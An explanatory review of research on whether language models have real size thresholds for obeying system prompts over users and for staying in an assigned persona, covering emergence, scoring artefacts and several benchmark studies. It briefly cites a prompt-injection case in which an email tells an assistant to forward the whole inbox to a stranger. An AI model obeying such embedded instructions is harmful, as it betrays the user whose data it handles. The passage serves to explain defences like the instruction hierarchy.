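# Are there real capability thresholds for following layered instructions and holding a persona?

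## Layered instructions, personas and what would count as a threshold

Large language models produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Most people use them through a product whose company has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. A system prompt may set rules for the output or tell the model to play a character. Developers often say that a model needs some minimum size before it can dependably stay in character or keep to the system prompt when a user asks for something else. Researchers disagree about whether any such minimum exists, partly because "threshold" can mean several different things.

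A system prompt might require every reply to be in JSON, a data format for software, while the user asks for an explanation in plain English. No single reply can satisfy both. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts of this kind, swapping which instruction came from the system prompt and which from the user. When given only one of the two instructions, every model followed it at least 94 percent of the time. When the instructions conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10 to 96 percent across models.

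A persona usually fails more slowly. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, give the example of a Socratic tutor, a model told to ask probing questions and leave the answer to the student. It may do so for ten exchanges, then write out the solution when the student loses patience. Such a lapse can hurt learning. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, cites a randomized study in which students with an unguarded chatbot did better in practice but worse on a later test without it. A Socratic version of the same model kept the practice gain without lowering test results. Pisan, who built a tutor of this sort, writes that a prompt alone does not reliably stop a capable model from giving the student the answer.

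Following layered instructions and holding a persona overlap. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a developer tells a maths tutor not to give away answers, and a user asks for just the answer to x² + 2x + 1 = 0, "pretty please". If the tutor gives in at once, it has followed the wrong instruction, but if it holds out until the thirtieth message, it is more natural to say that it has lost its persona. Anyone testing for a threshold has to decide which failure to count, since model size might affect one and not the other.

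### Messages and their order of priority

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, in which special markers separate the messages and label their sources. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes system messages, written by the application's developer; user messages, written by the person typing; the model's own outputs; and tool outputs, such as search results or code output. It argues that models of the time often gave all of this text the same priority. For example, an email assistant might read an email containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and follow it. The paper compares this to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges.

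Their remedy was the instruction hierarchy, an order of priority in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank tool outputs. A model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones. If the system message sets up a car sales bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should switch to Spanish. If the user tells it to sell a car for one dollar, the bot should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. Wallace and colleagues generated examples of compatible and conflicting instructions and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on them. The hierarchy therefore began as a convention that a developer taught to a model, and learning to predict internet text would not obviously teach a model to rank one speaker over another.

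The terms have changed since then. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, reserves system messages for OpenAI, ranks developers below that level and users below developers, and gives tool outputs no authority by default. Wallace and colleagues' system message is therefore closer to a developer message in OpenAI's current scheme. Most of the tests on open models have only a system and a user level. The ranking is also an aim, and OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully match the document.

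Following an instruction and deciding which of two takes priority are different abilities, and a score on conflict trials depends on both. The measure of interest is conflict compliance, the share of conflict trials in which a model follows the higher-priority instruction and not the lower one. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated the two abilities by running each task three ways. The reference setting put all the instructions in a single user message, the aligned setting spread compatible instructions over several levels, and the conflict setting added a lower-level instruction that clashed with the main one. GPT-4o averaged 91.9 out of 100 in the reference setting, 91.0 in the aligned setting and 70.0 under conflict. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, averaged 92.3, 78.8 and 14.0. A tester who ran only the conflict setting might have concluded that the Llama model could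 not follow instructions, although it scored about the same as GPT-4o in the reference setting.

Conversely, OpenAI's researchers warn that a model can fail a conflict trial even when it ranks the sources correctly, because the instruction is too complicated for it. Recording how a model fails helps to separate these cases. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) sort replies into those that satisfy only the higher-priority instruction, only the lower-priority one, or neither. A model that mostly follows the lower-priority instruction evidently can carry out instructions of that kind but has ranked them the wrong way round or not at all. Replies that satisfy neither are harder to interpret because the model may have lacked the skill or tried to satisfy both instructions.

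### What it means to hold a persona

Models learn to play characters during pre-training, when a developer trains a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Predicting what a character would say next amounts to being able to voice that character. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to act as one character, the helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) treat this assistant as the model's default persona, the one it shows when nobody has asked for another. An assigned persona is a character, role or personality that a prompt tells the model to adopt instead.

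"Holding" an assigned persona can mean adopting it at all. Lu and colleagues graded this on three levels across 275 roles. A model fully plays a role if it takes on the character and never mentions being an AI. It somewhat plays the role if it identifies as an AI but shows some of the character's traits, and otherwise it does not play the role. For example, a model assigned the role of a lawyer somewhat plays it if it introduces itself as a language model that can offer legal advice.

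Holding a persona can also mean consistency, or giving much the same answers when a tester repeats the test or rewords the prompt. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) assigned models personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. They wrote each persona in three equivalent wordings and ran each wording 50 times per model. In each run, the model filled in a questionnaire about itself and wrote a short narrative, which other models rated without seeing the persona. They measured consistency by the spread of the scores.

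Holding a persona can also mean maintaining it over many turns of one conversation. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested this with 18-turn conversations, which they scored at turns 6, 12 and 18. Persona drift is a change in expressed character over the course of a conversation.

A persona can be stable by one measure and not by another. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) reports questionnaire scores that hardly varied between separate runs but rose during a conversation in four of five models. Consistency also does not show that a model has adopted its persona, because a model that ignores the persona and always answers as the default assistant will look extremely consistent. A measure of persona stability, meaning how little the expressed character changes across wordings, repeated tests or turns, is therefore of little use unless someone has checked that the model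 expressed the assigned character in the first place.

### Size, loss and emergence

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and "8B" in a model's name means it has about eight billion of them. Below, "scale" means parameter count unless the text specifies training compute (the total arithmetic spent on training) or training loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, which is split into small pieces called tokens. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and these values are averaged over all tokens. A token given a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39, and a token predicted with certainty has a loss of zero.

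A scaling law is a formula that links loss to scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that only encode vocabulary and position) and measured loss on text held back from training. With ample data and training, the loss L for a model of N parameters followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

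Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and increasing them tenfold multiplies it by about 0.84. The curve has no steps. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it could fall smoothly even if a particular skill changed abruptly.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases that looked like thresholds. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Performance stays near chance up to some critical scale, then climbs well above chance. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model family, scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until the version with 13 billion parameters. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call Wei and colleagues'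 definition the most used in the academic literature.

Wei and colleagues were more careful than later summaries suggest. They wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data might lower it. They also noted that scoring only exact matches can make gradual gains look like a jump, but they thought this did not fully explain the jumps, because some also appeared on classification tasks.

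Their caution about training data is a reason to compare sizes within a model family, meaning models from one developer and generation with similar architecture and training. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested three sizes of one such family, Google's Gemma 4. If a 70-billion-parameter model from one company beats an 8-billion-parameter model from another, size is only one of many differences between them. Families are still imperfect controls, since a developer may post-train its small and large models differently.

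### Three senses of "threshold"

An apparent threshold is a sharp rise in a reported score between two model sizes. A genuine threshold is a jump or change of slope that remains when the tester scores each item on a continuous scale, such as the probability of a correct response, instead of as pass or fail. A practical cutoff is the size at which a model becomes reliable enough for some use, whether performance improves gradually or suddenly with size.

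Whether a curve looks sharp depends on its units. Percentages compress differences near 0 and 100, and log-odds spread them out. For a success rate p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A rate of 50 percent gives 0, 90 percent gives about 2.2, and 99 percent gives about 4.6. On this scale, going from 50 to 90 percent is about as large a step as going from 90 to 99 percent, because the odds of success rise about ninefold in the first step and elevenfold in the second. Rates below 50 percent give the corresponding negative values.

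The figures below are invented. They describe a model family in which every fourfold increase in size adds 2 to the log-odds of meeting a single requirement. Each test prompt has five equally hard, independent requirements, and a reply passes only if it meets all five.

| Parameters | Chance of meeting one requirement | Log-odds of that chance | Replies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12% | −2 | 0% |
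| 2 billion | 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 8 billion | 88% | 2 | 53% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 4 | 91% |
| 128 billion | 99.8% | 6 | 99% |

The table shows no genuine threshold, because the log-odds of passing rise by the same amount at every step. The pass rate does have an apparent threshold between 2 and 8 billion parameters, where it jumps from 3 to 53 percent. Practical cutoffs depend on the pass rate a company needs. Among the sizes listed, the cutoff is 32 billion parameters if nine replies in ten must pass, and 128 billion if 98 in 100 must.

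Suppose the 2-billion model had done no better than the smallest one, with log-odds of −2. The log-odds would then stay flat before jumping by 4, which would be a genuine threshold. But the only change in the last column would be a 0 in place of the 3, and a tester with fifty prompts could easily miss that difference, so pass rates alone cannot show whether there is a threshold. Binary scoring, which marks each response as pass or fail, loses information even when there is only one requirement, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt get the same mark.

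There are three competing explanations for the reported thresholds for layered instructions and personas. The first is that the thresholds are real because a network below a certain size lacks the mechanisms the task requires. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a similar case, a retrieval problem that a network with too few layers cannot solve. The second, which extends a 2023 critique of emergent abilities by Schaeffer and colleagues, is that the underlying skills improve smoothly with size and pass/fail scoring makes the improvement look like a jump. The third is that size is mostly a proxy for training, so a small model with the right post-training can rank instructions or keep a character better than a much larger model without it.

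## The case that thresholds are real

The case for real capability thresholds requires examples where performance stays flat and then rises, even under continuous scoring. Several studies report this pattern, and one from 2026 puts a threshold at about 3 billion parameters. Most of these studies tested exam questions, arithmetic or other tasks that have little to do with system prompts or personas, so they are mainly evidence about whether language models can have thresholds at all.

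### A turning point in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mix of text, with the same basic architecture and way of splitting text into tokens. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size.

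On eight of the 12 sets, scores rose from the beginning as loss fell. The other four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), C-Eval (a similar collection in Chinese), and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems. On these, all three models stayed at chance, which is 25 percent for MMLU's four-option questions, until their loss fell to about 2.2. Their scores then improved gradually. Checkpoints with the same loss scored about the same, whatever the size of the model. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens of training, stayed close to chance on these four sets.

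The threshold is therefore in loss, and it implies a threshold in size only if the training data stay fixed. In that case the loss of a model with N parameters follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants. An ability that appears once loss falls below a value η will appear once N exceeds N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). With more or better data, a smaller model can reach the same loss. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, thanks to more training tokens and better filtering of the data. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, likewise defends emergence as genuine but denies that it comes simply from adding parameters.

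Accuracy on a multiple-choice question is pass or fail, so the flat stretch might have come from the scoring. Du and colleagues checked this by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct option showed the same turn. The other measure, the Brier score, needs more careful interpretation. It sums the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. This score did improve before the threshold, which looks like gradual learning.

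They answer that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. A model that always gives all four options 25 percent scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that always puts 100 percent on option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that switches from the second method to the first halves its score but is still guessing. The checkpoints did better than 0.75 only after their loss had passed the threshold. The same reasoning applies to an earlier finding that models' probabilities for correct answers rise smoothly during training. Their probabilities for wrong answers may be rising too, in which case the models are no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

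Another objection is that models may know some of the answers before they can reply in the required format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute jumps on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. But RACE, a reading test that Du and colleagues presented in a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU turns late because its questions are harder. The maths problems aren't multiple-choice, but Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match, so the scoring objection could apply to them. The evidence for a real turn is good for MMLU and C-Eval and weaker for the maths. The loss figure of 2.2 also doesn't carry over to other model families, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer splits it into tokens.

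### Training runs that split into two groups

Developers usually train only one large model at each size, so nobody knows how differently it might have turned out. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. In one experiment, they trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. The smallest networks all failed. At many larger sizes, the results formed two clusters, separating the networks that could add the longer numbers from those that could not.

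A smooth average can hide such a split. Suppose successful networks score 90 percent, unsuccessful ones score 0, and 20, 50 and 80 percent of networks succeed at three increasing sizes. The average score rises from 18 to 45 to 72 percent, although no network scores near 45. Someone who trained one network at each size would see a jump from 0 to 90, and the size at which it appeared would depend on chance. In the addition experiment, the average rose fairly smoothly while the most common score jumped.

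Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters, since a single wrong digit fails the whole answer. The researchers therefore devised a continuous measure:

error = average over test problems of (highest loss on any one token)

They computed the loss on each token given the correct earlier tokens, so an early mistake did not affect the loss on later ones. A small change in the network's predictions changes this loss only slightly. They used the highest loss because mistakes are rare and an average would hide them. For example, if a network gives 39 correct digits a probability of 0.99 each and the fortieth a probability of 0.01, it will almost always get the sum wrong. Its average loss is only 0.12, but its highest loss is 4.6. The networks still formed two clusters under this measure.

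The second cluster appeared abruptly once networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads carry information between tokens.) Zhao and colleagues call this the minimum capacity for the task. The share of successful runs rose gradually beyond that point, and most runs succeeded only at a larger size. An ability may therefore have a real minimum size well below the size at which people first notice it.

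They also tested two language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training each from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they randomized the final layers 80 times and continued training on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the mix, versions of the smaller model split into two clusters, one scoring near 0 percent because it failed to give valid answers and the other scoring 25 percent or above. The larger model consistently scored about 25 percent or more. The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU. But when the MMLU share rose above 20 percent, all 80 versions of the smaller model reached the higher cluster, so more training on MMLU could make up for smaller size. Because the versions shared most of their parameters, separate full training runs might vary more or less than they did.

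Another of their experiments comes closer to a conflict between instructions. They trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. They then tested the networks on sentences for which the rules give different questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Networks with three layers scored around 70 percent and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most applied the correct rule, moving the main auxiliary, every time, but some applied the wrong one every time. If conflicts between system prompts and users work in a similar way, a larger model might follow one of the two more consistently, but not necessarily the system prompt.

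A company deploys a model from a single training run, and that model either has the skill or lacks it, even if scale has a smooth effect on the average over many runs. This also weakens claims about where a threshold lies, because most model families offer only one run at each size. A jump between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model might therefore be partly chance.

### A sudden change during training

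Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for jumps during training. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time and repeated the run with five seeds. Between about epochs 230 and 250 of 600, the average length of the real words it produced rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of non-words peaked and then collapsed, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

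They answer the scoring objection by noting that several continuous measures changed together. One was the variance of word counts divided by their mean, calculated separately for real words and non-words across 21-word windows of output. Early on, the ratio was near 1 for real words and lower for non-words, and later this reversed. The reversal is weak evidence of a sudden change. If each word has an independent chance p of being real, the ratio is 1 − p for real words and p for non-words, so the reversal will occur however gradually p rises. The jump in word length is harder to explain by a gradual rise.

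Even if the jump is real, it happened at one model size, so it cannot show that a model needs some minimum number of parameters. It suggests that abrupt learning does not require a large model. Hong and Hong also do not establish what changed inside the network. This matters because Berti and colleagues argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They look for an internal mechanism that explains the ability and ask whether altering it changes the behavior. By their account, researchers have not yet applied this test to most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

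### A reported threshold near 3 billion parameters

Chauhan and Pendyala (2026) explicitly report a threshold in *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*. HAProxy is software that spreads web requests across a group of servers. In their experiment, about a third of the servers were faulty and returned errors on 5 percent of requests. Every ten seconds, a language model read the servers' statistics and could reduce a server's share of the traffic, take the server out of use or bring it back. The system prompt gave the model the goal of eliminating the errors and a method for doing so.

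The study tested 15 open models from five families in 224 ten-minute runs, plus 16 runs with no model in charge. It gives the threshold in active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. That means all the parameters in a dense model, but only a fraction in a mixture-of-experts model. Models above roughly 3 billion active parameters typically cut errors by about 88 percent. Models below that were unreliable, and in the worst case, a 2-billion-parameter model caused nearly eight times as many errors as leaving the servers alone.

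Two models were exceptions. Gemma 4 E2B did well with 2 billion active parameters, and Granite 4.0 Micro, a dense model from IBM, did poorly with 3 billion. The last column below shows the share of runs in which a model took every faulty server out of use at some point and never removed a healthy one.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 50% |
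| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 billion | 2 billion | 38% |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 3 billion | 3 billion | 50% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 94% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 billion | 5 billion | 94% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4 billion | 8 billion | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 3 billion | 30 billion | 69% |

Both exceptions disappear if one counts total parameters instead. All seven models with 3 billion or fewer fell short, and all eight with 4 billion or more reached the higher level. This cleaner boundary does not establish a genuine threshold, because exact success is an all-or-nothing score. In the Qwen3.5 family, exact success rose from 25 to 38 to 100 percent at 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. A score that gives credit for partly correct choices rose more evenly over the same three models, from 0.66 to 0.81 to 1.00.

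Chauhan and Pendyala can reply that the drop in errors is itself a continuous measure, and that models of very different designs ended up at the same level. But that level is probably close to the best possible score, because models typically took one to two minutes to remove the first faulty server and could not undo the errors that had already happened. Scores that approach a ceiling flatten out whether or not there is a threshold below it. The researchers also used only one random seed, one system prompt and one kind of fault. Their result is a useful practical cutoff for this job. It shows which models could carry out a standing instruction, but the test never had a user ask them to disobey it.

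### Tasks that need several skills at once

A task may also appear to have a threshold because it combines several skills. To follow a system prompt when a user wants something else, a model must at least interpret both instructions, detect the conflict and identify which has priority. The last skill to develop determines when the model can do the whole task. Suppose a task needs five independent skills, four of which work 95 percent of the time and the fifth 5 percent. The model succeeds about 4 percent of the time. If a larger model improves only on the fifth skill, to 90 percent, it succeeds about 73 percent of the time.

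Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small image generators on pictures of shapes that varied in form, color and size. They left out some combinations and then asked the models for the missing ones. The ability to produce these appeared suddenly during training. The researchers attribute this to the score being the product of three probabilities, one for each property. They warn against applying the result directly to large models.

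This argument can also be used against real thresholds. Multiplying several smoothly improving skills gives a steep curve even though none of them jumps, as in the invented five-requirement test above. Composition produces a real threshold only if the last skill arrives abruptly. Defenders of the argument can reply that partial success is sometimes worthless, for instance when a system prompt tells a model to keep a password secret. That justifies a practical cutoff, but it isn't evidence about the shape of the underlying curve.

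Theory does not settle the matter either, since whether it predicts a threshold depends partly on what researchers choose to measure. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) predicts that a model must be scaled up tenfold to handle pairs of skills as well as it handled single ones, and tenfold again for groups of four. Models would then master complex tasks at much larger scales than simple ones, but without a sudden change. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) contrasts this kind of account with others that include a sudden transition. One of those measures emergence by the largest group of connected skills a model has learned, which grows abruptly once there is enough text for each skill.

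### Results on conflicts and personas

None of the experiments described so far assigned a persona or tested conflicts between a system prompt and a user. The closest reported result to a size threshold for such conflicts comes from Balp-Straffon and colleagues. They estimated how much authority an instruction gains from being in the system message by comparing two setups, one that split conflicting instructions between the system and user messages and one that put both in the user message. In the Gemma 4 family, they found no gain for E2B, the smallest model, but scores of 0.19 for E4B and 0.45 for the 31-billion-parameter model.

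This might be a threshold between E2B and E4B, or a gradual rise that is too small to detect in the smallest model. Three sizes with one training run each are too few to tell which. The result does show that a threshold found on one task may not hold on another. Gemma 4 E2B succeeded in the server experiment, where it followed a system prompt that nobody contradicted, but it gave system messages no special weight in a conflict. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) also compares small models of different sizes, but its conflicts are between an instruction and the usual way of doing a familiar task.

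For personas, there is even less sign of a threshold. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) assigned personas to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and measured how much their accuracy changed. On a test of instruction following, the change was large at every size, although a change in accuracy does not show that the models stayed in character.

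Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models lose less performance when they take on a persona. They estimated this using a regression with a single coefficient for size, which can detect a general trend but not a step at a particular size.

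## The case that thresholds come from scoring

A model family can improve steadily while its test scores jump, if the test gives no credit for partial improvement. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that this explains many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The main cause it identifies is a score that turns small changes in a model's error rate into large changes in the result. The other is a test with too few questions to detect the rare successes of small models.

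### Scoring the same answers twice

The argument starts from scaling laws. If loss falls smoothly with model size, the probability p of getting any one token right rises smoothly too. An exact-match test passes an answer of L tokens only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of passing is about p^L, whereas the average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, as p rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, the average number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps from 3.5 to 2 to 0.5, but the pass rate rises from 0.2 to 8 to 59 percent.

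Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. When only exact matches counted as correct, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. Performance on this measure improved smoothly with size.

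They also generated more test problems. On this larger test, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

Berti and colleagues object that an answer only one token away from correct can still be far off. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so a model that answers 2724 has one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also object that the graph for the larger test has a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent looks gentle. This second objection partly misses the point, because p^L predicts a steep rise on an ordinary axis, and the logarithmic graph mainly shows that the small models were not at zero. But the data include no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so they cannot rule out a change of slope in that range.

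The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps with a ratio from earlier work:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / (median change between neighboring sizes)

At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring methods produced any candidate emergent abilities. In a separate list that Wei labeled by hand, over 92 percent of the emergent abilities appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model ranks the correct option first and 0 otherwise. Berti and colleagues think the ratio's cutoff of 100 was too strict. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would have a ratio of only 8.5, although the last step looks like a jump. The hand-labeled list avoids that problem, but the 92 percent partly depends on how many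 tasks use those two scores.

Schaeffer and colleagues also took some tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps in multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, since Du and colleagues later showed that a Brier score can improve while a model is still guessing. Berti and colleagues add that the check covered only three tasks, one of which had shown no jump before rescoring.

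Chance may explain some of the remaining apparent thresholds. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 model families, or roughly 88,000 possible combinations. Anyone who searches that many performance curves will find a few that jump by chance.

### Jumps made on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports that image models gained abilities abruptly with size, so they tried to produce the effect themselves. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff. With certain cutoffs, the networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to rebuild images.

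In another experiment, the researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with model size. When they gave credit only for getting every character in a sequence right, the curve resembled that of a published emergent ability. All-or-nothing scoring had the same effect with a different kind of network and handwritten digits.

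These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular published jump. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that language models may still have genuine emergent abilities. They produced jumps in two different ways, by applying a cutoff to a smooth quantity and by requiring everything to be correct. Both methods are common in tests of instruction following and personas.

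### A pass mark on a smooth score

Suppose a grader could give every reply a quality score Z, and a reply passes if its score is above a cutoff t. Then

pass rate = P(Z > t)

Let m be a model's average quality and s a measure of how much its replies vary around that average. If the variation has a logistic shape, which looks much like a bell curve, the pass rate is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − t)/s))

and taking log-odds gives

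ln(p / (1 − p)) = (m − t) / s

If s stays constant, the log-odds rise in a straight line with average quality.

In an invented example, average quality is 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 at five model sizes, and the pass mark is 70. If individual responses vary widely around the average (s = 10), the pass rates are 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88 percent. If they vary less (s = 2.5), the pass rates are 0, 2, 50, 98 and 100 percent. The second series looks like a threshold at the third size, although average quality rises 10 points at every step in both. Raising the pass mark to 80 would move the jump to the fourth size.

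The jump is therefore sharper when replies vary less. In the extreme case, a tester tries a single prompt and always takes the model's most likely reply. The result has to flip from fail to pass in one step, however slowly the model family improves. A test with many prompts of varied difficulty gives a more gradual curve.

Variation can change with model size. If larger models are more consistent, the variation s falls as the average quality m rises, and the log-odds curve will bend upward above the pass mark even though m is rising steadily. A bend in log-odds is better evidence of a real threshold than a jump in percentages, but researchers still need to check it against the underlying scores.

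### Many rules and one mark

The chances of following each rule in a system prompt multiply, just as the chances of getting each part of a long answer right do. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ, so the effect is small with a few rules and large with many.

| Chance of following each rule | Passes with 10 rules | Passes with 80 rules |
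|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.000002% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 60% | 2% |
| 98% | 82% | 20% |

To pass a test of n rules half the time, a model must follow each rule with probability p = 0.5^(1/n), which is 93.3 percent for ten rules and 99.1 percent for 80. The size at which models seem to acquire the ability therefore depends on how many rules the tester wrote.

In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) calculate how far the threshold moves when a test requires more rules. If the failure rate on one rule is proportional to 1/size^α, where size is model size, then requiring n rules instead of one multiplies the necessary size by about n^(1/α). For example, if failures halve with every fourfold increase in size, then α = 0.5, and going from 10 rules to 80 multiplies the necessary size by 8², or 64. For the same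 model family, a tester with 10 rules might report a threshold at 1 billion parameters, and a tester with 80 might report one at 64 billion.

They also asked a range of current models for answers containing several fields. The exact-match score stayed near zero until one model succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly. They suggest separating the two kinds of threshold by letting models revise their answers using feedback from an automatic checker. If a model can act on the feedback, revision removes a threshold that comes from scoring but leaves a real gap in arithmetic ability.

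### Essays with up to 160 rules

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs, an exact first word, an exact closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or prohibited particular words. A program checked every rule. Each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules, half with the rules in the system prompt and half in the user message, in four formats.

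The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule. The last column is the ten-rule result raised to the fourth power, an estimate of the 40-rule result if each rule were as easy to follow as in the ten-rule test.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | Estimate for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% | 77% |
| Gemini Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% | 71% |
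| Claude Haiku | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 28% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% | 12% |

At 80 rules, Gemini Flash wrote three perfect essays, Qwen 27B wrote one, and the other three models wrote none. At 120 and 160 rules, no model wrote any. Eliav describes this as a hard floor. But a model that followed each rule 95 percent of the time would produce a perfect 120-rule essay about once in 470 attempts, so zero perfect essays in 160 attempts could occur without any special limit on the number of rules a model can handle.

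Multiplication alone comes close to explaining Qwen 27B's results, but the other models did much worse than the estimate. Sonnet 5's result at ten rules implies that it followed each rule 99.4 percent of the time, while its result at 40 implies only 96.5 percent. The change in the mix of rules should have helped, because the five fixed rules, which Eliav considers harder, fell from half of the ten-rule test to an eighth of the 40-rule test. Adding rules evidently made the individual rules harder to follow, perhaps because dozens of required words had to fit within the same word limit. This loss of performance is real, though the strict score exaggerates it.

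In at least one case, the average share of rules followed, which Eliav calls adherence, declined later than the share of perfect essays. In curves fitted to the results, Claude Haiku's adherence bent at about 98 rules when they were in the system prompt and 104 when they were in the user message. Its share of perfect essays had already reached zero at 80 rules.

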